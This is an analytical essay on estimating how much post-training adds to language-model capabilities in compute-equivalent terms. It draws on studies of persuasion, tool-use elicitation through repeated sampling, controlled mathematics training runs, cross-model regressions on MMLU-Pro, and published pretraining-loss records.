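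One of the original examples is a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Training it on feedback about each step, instead of only the final answer, raised the share of solved problems by about 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher, so the compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a lower bound on a method's gain. For example, if an improved model beats an unimproved one trained with 20 times the compute, the method is worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the methods they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Their measure excludes the compute needed to run the improved model, which can be 100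 times higher for methods that generate many answers and choose one.

The formula is unreliable when the curve is nearly flat. As b approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit, so a huge compute-equivalent gain may only mean that extra compute barely improves the score. For example, Google fine-tuned its general model PaLM on mathematical and scientific papers to make Minerva. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which puts the gain above 67. The straight-line formula gives 1,700, or 1.2 million if Minerva also writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. Scores near the ceiling cause a similar problem, because larger models have little room to improve.

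The slope also affects comparisons between domains. If post-training adds 1.2 to the log-odds in two domains, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 in one and 1.2 in the other, the compute-equivalent gains are 32-fold and 10-fold, even though post-training raised the log-odds equally. A domain that responds weakly to compute will therefore tend to look as if it responds strongly to targeted post-training. Analysts should report the gain and the slope as well as their ratio.

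### A persuasion experiment with a common baseline

An ideal study would give models of many sizes the same general preparation, measure how their scores rise with compute, and then add training for one domain. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design, but it covers political persuasion, a domain that none of the usual benchmarks covers.

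The experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model's persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the participants who talked with it and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

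For the baseline, the researchers tuned base models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families on the same 100,000 general conversations. Base models need some tuning like this to hold a proper conversation, but it did not target persuasion. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and their compute varied by a factor of about 5,000. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.83 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 1.42 to 2.25. A more flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line.

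Models with their developers' own post-training showed no reliable trend, with a slope of 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute (interval −1.18 to 1.85). That interval includes the baseline's slope, but a direct comparison found a significant difference between the two. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a larger effect (11.8 points) than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates put the compute of both at more than five times GPT-4o's. Someone who tested only finished products could easily conclude that persuasion hardly depends on compute.

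Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of making the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models more persuasive. Supervised tuning, which trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would change opinion most. This added 2.32 points.

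The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive by selecting among their replies, without changing the models themselves. This required generating 12 replies for each one sent. The small Llama model also benefited from having a much larger model judge its replies. The 2.32 points therefore measure the effect of a whole system built for persuasion, and tuning the persuading model alone added almost nothing.

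Selection also helped less when developers had already done extensive post-training, adding only 0.63 points on average to models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

### What the persuasion gains are worth in compute

Hackenburg and colleagues do not report the conversions below, which are calculated from their published figures. Dividing the gain from the reward model by the baseline slope gives 2.32/1.83, or 1.27. Choosing replies for persuasiveness therefore had the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by 10^1.27, or about 18. Given the uncertainty in the slope alone, that factor could be anywhere from 11 to 43.

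A rough check supports this. The 405-billion-parameter Llama used about 50 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter one, so the baseline slope predicts a difference of 3.1 points. The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which nearly closes that gap.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, a larger gain than the reward model's. At the slope for all models together, 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, this gain equals 10^(3.5/1.59), or about 160 times the compute. Given the uncertainty in that slope, the multiple could be anywhere from about 40 to 1,900. The slope for developers' own models would give a multiple of 87 billion, which is meaningless because that curve is nearly flat.

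Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to post-training, although outsiders can't check what else OpenAI changed. There is also no evidence that OpenAI was training for persuasion. The newer version may have improved because of a general change in style, since models that made more factual claims in a conversation were usually more persuasive. General post-training thus seems to have changed the score more than a system built for persuasion did. Counting every gain above the baseline as the result of targeted training would greatly overstate OpenAI's effort on persuasion.

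A gain in persuasion can come with a loss in accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, and the newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points lower than the older version's. Supervised tuning had no reliable effect on persuasion but raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

### Whether base models already have the ability

Post-training can raise a score by teaching a model something new or by bringing out an ability it already has (elicitation). If the gain comes mainly from elicitation, compute-only curves from base models understate what pretraining compute has achieved, especially in domains where the ability is hardest to bring out.

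Repeated sampling is one way to look for hidden ability. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task on 2% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of solving the task at least once in 128 attempts. If a base model, given enough attempts, solves most of the tasks that its post-trained version solves, post-training has probably made existing abilities more reliable.

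In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared open base models with their developers' post-trained versions, using 14 such pairs. They chose tasks that require a series of actions, which seem more likely than mathematics to need new abilities because ordinary text contains few examples of them. BFCL asks a model to carry out requests by calling software functions, and WebShop asks it to find and buy a matching product in a simulated shop. ACEBench is a broader test of tool use.

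On a single attempt, the post-trained models succeeded far more often than their base models, averaging 43% against 16% on BFCL, 27% against 10% on WebShop, and 76% against 43% on ACEBench across eight of the pairs. For five of the pairs, the table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in 128 attempts, with the base model first.

| Model | BFCL | WebShop | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
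| Ministral 3 3B | 24% → 62% | 33% → 69% | 86% → 86% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 27% → 39% | 49% → 65% | 86% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% → 64% | 84% → 62% | 94% → 88% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 87% → 87% | 84% → 75% | 95% → 95% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91% → 84% | 88% → 56% | 94% → 91% |

Post-training mostly made the larger models more reliable, but it sometimes left them unable to solve tasks they could solve before. On WebShop, the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B solved every time rose from 0% to 26%, but the share it never solved rose from 12% to 44%. Post-training enabled the smallest models to solve many new tasks on BFCL and WebShop. Oh and colleagues think it taught them basic skills, such as writing a function call in the correct format.

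Format strongly affected the base models' results. The researchers gave them a simple prompt explaining how to call functions and parsed their answers leniently. Without this help, six of eight base models failed every BFCL task. The starting point of a compute-only curve for tool use could therefore vary widely with how much help the base models get.

### What the sharpening tax measures

Oh and colleagues summarize each comparison in one number. For a budget of K attempts, they calculate

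S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / ((K − 1)(1 − pass@1))

where pass@k is the share of tasks solved within k attempts and the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. S measures how much a model benefits from retrying tasks it failed the first time, and a success after many retries counts for more than an early one. The sharpening tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's S.

With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, but the base model solved more tasks than the post-trained model in only 26 of the 42, and in only 3 of the 14 on BFCL. For Gemma 4 12B on BFCL, the tax was positive even though the post-trained model solved 74% of tasks and the base model 47%. A post-trained model can have a positive tax just because it succeeds sooner after a failed first attempt. The share of tasks solved at least once is therefore a better measure of elicitation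 than the tax.

Researchers were already debating the same question in mathematics and coding. As Oh and colleagues recount, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtake versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to solve. Others think the answer depends on the training data.

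Repeated sampling is weaker evidence in domains where a lucky guess earns credit. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so the method can't measure knowledge on MMLU. Mathematics benchmarks that check only the final number have a milder version of this problem. Agent tasks are less affected because the checker examines what the model did, such as which product it bought.

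Reinforcement learning does not inevitably narrow the range of solutions a model finds. Oh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already tuned to follow instructions, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success on a single attempt from 21% to 47% but lowered success within 128 attempts from 77% to 55%. They then made the model's outputs more random during training on puzzles it kept failing and less random on those it had mastered. With this change, the model solved 61% of puzzles on a single attempt and 70% within 128. Much of the lost range therefore came from the training method.

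### Mathematics in controlled training runs

The training data for the released models in these comparisons is largely secret. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *EvoLM* by training more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. They first trained the models on educational web text, then gave most of them further pretraining on mathematics, supervised tuning on worked solutions, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

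A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens of web text and then given supervised tuning scored 6% on a corrected version of GSM8K. Adding 50 billion tokens of pretraining before the tuning, 42 billion of them mathematical, raised the score to 21%. Reinforcement learning also helped more as the amount of mathematical text grew, and without any such text it lowered some scores. This suggests that the model learned mathematics during the further pretraining and that reinforcement learning built on what it had learned.

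With the mathematical text included, reinforcement learning raised the same model's average on GSM8K and MATH from 12.8% to 17.5%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 34.5% to 45.1%. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the model could already solve the additional problems, since most post-trained models in the agent experiments were also ahead at small budgets. In a separate experiment that varied the length of reinforcement learning, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell substantially after the first four passes through the data, while correct answers became more frequent on the problems the model could solve. Qi and colleagues conclude that long reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more confident in solutions it could already find.

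The same training on mathematics also raised the model's average on four other kinds of task, including reasoning about code and tables, from 23.8% to 28.2%, almost as much as it raised the mathematics average. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points outside mathematics and 5.8 within it. Some of the mathematics gain therefore probably comes from a general improvement in answering questions.

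These runs also show how much a compute-equivalent gain depends on whether the extra compute goes to more text or a larger model. Reinforcement learning added 4.7 points to the 1-billion-parameter model. Without reinforcement learning, doubling the model's web text added 1.3 points, and making the model four times larger added 9.2. The 4.7-point gain is therefore equivalent to about 12 times the compute if we extrapolate from the text increase, but only about twice the compute if we use the size increase. The second figure is more trustworthy because it lies within the tested range, whereas the first assumes that a nearly flat curve continues.

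### Measuring elicitation by how little training it takes

If a model already has an ability, a small adjustment should be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tests this by limiting how many parameters fine-tuning can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in every 800,000.

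Across several domains, model families and model sizes, the share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters rose. So few parameters seem unlikely to store much new mathematics or factual knowledge, so most of the gain on these tasks was probably elicitation. The paper presents the method as a possible way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

*Bits That Count* (2026) measures, in bits, how much useful information a model takes from its training data. When the model already had an ability, a single example was sometimes enough for it to reach much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The measurements changed as expected in controlled experiments that varied whether a model had relevant prior knowledge. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions and following instructions.

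Either method could improve a comparison between domains. Suppose that mathematics and coding both gain 20 points from post-training, but the mathematics gain requires training only 100 parameters and the coding gain requires training 10 million. Most of the mathematics gain would then be credited to pretraining, and a fair compute-only curve would include it. The coding gain would more plausibly come from the targeted training.

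These studies suggest that when the base model is large or has seen plenty of relevant text, post-training mostly elicits capabilities the model already has. Teaching new capabilities matters more for small models and for domains that pretraining covered poorly. The evidence is weakest for the heavy reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. Oh and colleagues consider it an open question whether such training does more than elicit existing capabilities.

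### The gains side by side

The table lists the estimates by domain. "None" means the starting models had already been trained for the domain, or that nobody outside the developer knows whether they had.

| Domain | Study and training | Untargeted baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Davidson and colleagues: tuning on scientific papers | PaLM | More than 67 times the compute |
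| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Davidson and colleagues: same tuning | PaLM | About 5 times |
| Science knowledge (MMLU's STEM questions) | Davidson and colleagues: same tuning | PaLM | About 5 times |
| Mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) | Qi and colleagues: reinforcement learning | None | 4.7 points; about 2 or 12 times |
| Programming puzzles | Davidson and colleagues: tuning on the model's own checked solutions | GPT-Neo | More than 22 times |
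| Following instructions | Davidson and colleagues: human demonstrations and preferences | GPT-3 | More than 3,900 times |
| Persuasion | Hackenburg and colleagues: choosing replies with a reward model | Llama 3.1 with general chat tuning | 2.32 points; about 18 times |
| Tool use (BFCL) | Oh and colleagues: developers' full post-training | None | 27 points; no slope available |

The rows don't rank the domains reliably. The same tuning helped as much as using more than 67 times the compute on MATH, but only about 5 times on GSM8K. That gap is larger than the gap between many of the domains. The figure for following instructions is inflated because human raters judged the results by the same kind of preference that the training had rewarded. This preference-based training produced no gain on many other language benchmarks.

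Even so, the gains are large on instruction following and competition mathematics and small on knowledge, which matches the gaps Zhang, Jin and colleagues found between base models and the capability boundary. The two sets of estimates come from different models and methods, so their agreement makes it more likely that domains differ in how much they gain from targeted post-training.

Factual knowledge is hard to place in the table. Davidson and colleagues found that letting a model use tools such as a question-answering system improved its performance on factual questions as much as increasing compute more than 20-fold. But the tool supplied the facts, so the gain is little evidence of how well the model itself can learn them. None of the studies in the table measures creative writing, the domain where people most often suspect that developers' neglect has slowed progress.

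### A design with matched controls

To settle the question, a study would need to start with base models trained with one recipe and no mid-training, spanning at least three orders of magnitude in compute. Each model would have to come from a completed training run. Qi and colleagues found that a checkpoint from partway through a longer run had almost the same base scores as a model trained fully on 40 billion tokens. But after the same tuning, the checkpoint solved only 9% of the easiest MATH problems within 16 attempts, compared with 18% for the completed model.

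Every model would get the same general chat tuning, as in the persuasion experiment, and the researchers would then make several copies of each. One copy would train on a mixture of tasks unrelated to any of the domains. Each of the others would train for mathematics, coding, factual knowledge or writing, using the same methods and the same amount of compute. The targeted gain would be the difference in scores between a specialized copy and the general one. Subtracting the general copy's score removes the benefit of reinforcement learning in general, which accounted for most of the improvement on MATH500 in *Where and What to Reward?*.

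Training in different domains has no common unit, so the researchers would need to try several amounts in each domain and continue until the gains leveled off. They would also test every copy of the model in every domain, give it many attempts where answers can be checked, and repeat some of the tuning with only a few trainable parameters. They would count a compute-equivalent gain only if a larger general copy had actually reached the specialized copy's score.

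If the general copies improved at the same rate in every domain but targeting added far more in mathematics, developers' choices would better explain why mathematics leads. If targeting added similar amounts everywhere and the general copies improved faster in mathematics, the domain itself would better explain the lead. The gain from targeting might also grow with compute in some domains and shrink in others. No single number could then describe what post-training adds to a domain, and researchers would have to compare the curve for general models with the curve for specialized models.

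## Whether the baseline holds over time and for the largest models

Even a curve from perfectly matched experiments can go out of date, because training methods keep improving. It also may not hold for models much larger than those in the fit. Most compute-only curves rely on public base models, but the companies with the strongest current models rarely release their base models or publish their compute. Mertens and colleagues have the broadest evidence on both problems, because they study 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including closed ones such as GPT-4.5.

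### Separating compute, date and developer

Their equation for model i is

Y_i = β₀ + β_c log10(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

where Y is the log-odds of the model's MMLU-Pro score after correction for guessing, and β₀ is a constant. The other terms are:

- β_c log10(c_i), the contribution of training compute. The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 40% to about 60%.
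- δ_t, the contribution of the release date. The researchers divide the data into three periods and estimate how much better models from the later periods do than models from the first with the same compute and the same developer. They call this shared algorithmic progress.
- ν_j, the contribution of the developer. Ten major developers have their own terms, and the rest form three groups by the size of their models.
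- ε_i, whatever remains for the individual model, such as unusually good tuning.

Dividing a log-odds term by β_c (0.789) converts it into powers of ten of compute. Models from the last period scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. By the same method, Microsoft's models used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers' models did, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently.

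### Compute across all models and at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues measured how much each term matters by adding the terms to the equation in every possible order and averaging how much each improved the fit. Across all models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developers 14%, and release date about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Yet they also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier (the best models of their time).

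The two results are compatible because they compare different models. Models from the same developer and period differ widely in efficiency, with a gap of about 1.3 in log-odds between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The frontier result compares the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. By the researchers' figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which adds 2.9 in log-odds and outweighs most differences in efficiency. Most pairs of models in the sample differ much less in compute, so efficiency accounts for a large part of the difference between them.

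Compute's share of a frontier model's performance depends on where one starts counting compute, which is an arbitrary choice because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The researchers give the share as 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOPs, but starting at 10^23 would give 34% and 78%.

The change between the two models does not depend on a starting point. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher than the other model's. In this breakdown, compute alone contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer added 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3.

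### How far the frontier result can be trusted

GPT-4.5's compute, 10^27.6 FLOPs, is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the number. The researchers took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1. An overestimate would also make GPT-4.5 look less efficient than it is, which could explain part of the −1.3.

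机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He says most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOPs. That is at least 40 times less than the estimate for GPT-4.5. Either the estimate is far too high, or better pretraining and post-training have since made up for at least a 40-fold difference in compute. Both possibilities weaken the case for extending a compute curve fitted to early 2025 data.

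Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models and again found that compute contributed most at the frontier. The best late model was then DeepSeek-V3, whose score of 73.2% is 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's 30.2%. They attribute 1.5 of the difference to compute. (Their table gives the total as 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of the listed parts, 1.2.)

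A more serious problem with this check is that the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOPs, matches a count of all its 671 billion parameters, although the model activates only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, counting only the active parameters gives about 10^24.5 FLOPs. Compute would then contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8, or a little over a quarter. A full recount would also change the slope, since other models in the sample may have the same problem. But the claim that compute dominates at the frontier is less secure for open models than the published percentages suggest.

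The equation also assumes the same slope for small and large models, and the researchers' own subgroup results cast doubt on this. The last column below shows the result of applying their conversion formula to each group's coefficients.

| Models | Number | Log-odds gained per tenfold compute | Shared progress, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
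| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51 |

For the larger models, ten times the compute would raise a score of 40% to only about 52%. At that slope, a 5,000-fold increase would add 1.7 to the log-odds, roughly two thirds of the difference between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Shared progress would then have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 50, instead of 7.5. The groups are small, and the estimates of shared progress for major developers as a whole and for their smaller models are not statistically significant. Overestimated compute could also flatten the slope for large models. Still, a curve fitted mostly to small models could badly overpredict the benefit of scaling up large ones.

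The leaderboard supplied most of the sample, and 770 of its models derive from 211 base models. Post-training therefore accounts for much of the variation, so the results are not a baseline for untargeted models. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use when answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on compute.

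### Shared progress and spread in mathematics

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis for MATH Level 5 with 785 models. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. The spread in efficiency was also wider, at 186-fold compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. Based on these differences, they suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

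The difference in shared progress is weak evidence for this, because the estimate for mathematics lies well inside the 95% range for MMLU-Pro. The standard error on the MMLU-Pro term implies a range of roughly 3.6 to 16 times the compute, even ignoring uncertainty in the slope.

Some of the shared progress may also come from practice on test tasks rather than better methods. On MMLU-Pro, all of the progress came between the first and second periods. The log-odds gain over the first period was 0.70 by the second and 0.69 by the third. The second period began in October 2023, around the time that mentions of practice on test tasks began to appear in technical reports. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models lost their lead on MMLU when older and newer models were fine-tuned equally.

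The difference in spread is more striking because it remains after correcting for developer and date. Targeting would produce it if a developer tuned some of its models for mathematics and others for conversation. Low scores could also contribute, because many models solve few MATH Level 5 problems. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.7 to the log-odds, the same gain as from about eight times the compute at the MMLU-Pro slope. A model could gain that much just by learning to write its answers in the expected format.

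The researchers have published their data, so others could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the analysis with base models alone and with very low scores removed. If the 186-fold gap shrank to something like the gap on MMLU-Pro, post-training and noise would explain most of the difference. If it stayed wide, differences in pretraining text would be a more likely explanation. They could also check whether models that do unusually well in mathematics for their compute are only average on MMLU-Pro, as one would expect of mathematics specialists.

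### How better methods move the curve

If a new method makes training M times as compute-efficient at every scale, the compute-only curve moves left by log10 M and keeps its slope. The difference in slope between two domains would remain valid, but the old curve would predict scores that are too low for a given compute budget.

However, some methods work better at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which activating only part of a network is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOPs and by 4 at 10^25. That would make the curve about 11% steeper, because the benefit grows by 0.56 orders of magnitude while compute grows by five. Researchers who tested the method only on small models would hardly notice the benefit.

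Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time by letting β_c differ between periods. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, but neither increase was statistically significant. The 95% range for the total change is about −0.2 to +0.5, so the test could easily have missed a substantial change. It also used only MMLU-Pro. In Zhang and colleagues' coverage tests, the boundary for MMLU-Pro stayed fairly stable, but the one for mathematics moved.

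Better data also move the curve, perhaps by different amounts in different domains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a public training recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes (including changes to the network and the training settings) over the same period had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

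That budget is very small, and most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the ratio may differ for larger models or for written solutions. But if data drive most progress, a single factor probably won't update every domain's curve. For example, a corpus with better mathematical pages would raise mathematics scores more than history scores.

A curve therefore needs to be labelled with the release dates of the models used to fit it. An analyst who fitted a curve to the MMLU-Pro scores of models from early 2023 and applied it to a model from late 2024 would underpredict the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.7. If the curve predicted 40%, the model would score about 57%, and the analyst might attribute the extra 17 points to targeted training. If the error were larger in mathematics than in writing, mathematics would also seem to have had more targeted training than it did.

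Even models from the same year can need different curves. Magic, a company building coding agents, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. Its tests measure how well models predict text, including code from private repositories. Compared with a curve based on leading open models, Magic's model would look like the product of a huge targeted effort. Either a better general recipe or more code in the training data could produce the same result.

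### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published rare data on closed base models. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss, to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The data cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of the training data.

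Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904, about the level of GPT-4o, means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% on geometric average. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased model, which corresponds to about 48%.

The evidence supports the baseline's use of base models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in his reply *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Finished products differ far more than their base models do. The table gives figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. AECI is an index that combines results into one measure of capability.

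| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher on the index. The reasoning model o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. An analyst who plotted only finished products against compute could mistake that gain for a change in the baseline.

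### A sevenfold acceleration

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed how fast OpenAI's loss has fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish report on METR's work, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

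The size of the acceleration depends on the earlier rate as well as the later one. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from accumulated research and unused compute all at once. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, which METR thinks is partly because OpenAI's loss was unusually flat before then. If OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.04 a year instead of 0.022, the later rate would have been about four times the earlier one rather than seven.

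The measurement may also have changed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the figures may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a newer model divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the model's loss per token can be higher even when it predicts the code equally well. This could have hidden some progress before 2026. The commentary also notes that the sample of code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though the commentary's author doubts that it is.

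General measures of capability show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance by reasoning longer, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes. This tentative explanation would account for the large gains before 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat.

METR plots loss against time, and the record does not give each model's compute, so the acceleration, even if real, is not a measured shift in a compute-only curve. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better methods) lowers the loss by 0.1. The later trend would then require effective compute to grow about 36-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold before. That growth could come from 6 times more compute and methods 6 times as efficient, or from 18 times more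 compute and methods twice as efficient. The loss record would be identical in both cases, but the curve would have moved about 2.6 times as far along the logarithmic compute axis in the first case as in the second.

Loss on code alone also can't rank domains, because a ranking needs at least one other domain tested on the same models. OpenAI's loss on code might have fallen because its models improved at everything, or because it trained them on more code, and mathematics or fiction could have improved faster, slower or not at all. Anthropic's record doesn't supply the missing comparison. As oaoage explains, each company tests its models on its own code, so only the trends can be compared, not the levels.

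### What developers would need to publish

To measure the baseline at the frontier, outsiders would need each base model's loss on several fixed collections of text, such as code, mathematics, law, history and fiction. An independent organization could keep the collections private so that they don't leak into training data. Developers would report loss in bits per byte, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared, along with the release date and the pretraining compute, calculated from active parameters. They would also need to publish the share of training text from each domain and test the model before and after mid-training.

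Those figures still wouldn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods, because developers usually change both between releases. It would be most informative to also train smaller models with an old recipe and a new one at the same compute budgets. Researchers could update the curve by shifting it if the new recipe had the same advantage at every budget, but they would have to fit a new slope if the advantage grew with compute. Training another set of models with the old recipe on the new text would show how much of the change came from data.

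AI companies have probably run such experiments already. Davidson thinks they measure algorithmic progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data needed to judge how it depends on scale. Confidentiality is the main obstacle, since Pachocki acknowledges that even a single series of losses helps competitors. A developer could protect some of this information by publishing only the ratio between two domains' losses at each compute budget. If the ratio of mathematics loss to fiction loss fell with compute at similar rates under both the old and new recipes, recent changes in method would be unlikely to explain the faster improvement in mathematics. If the ratio fell only under the new recipe, the developer's choices would be the more likely cause.
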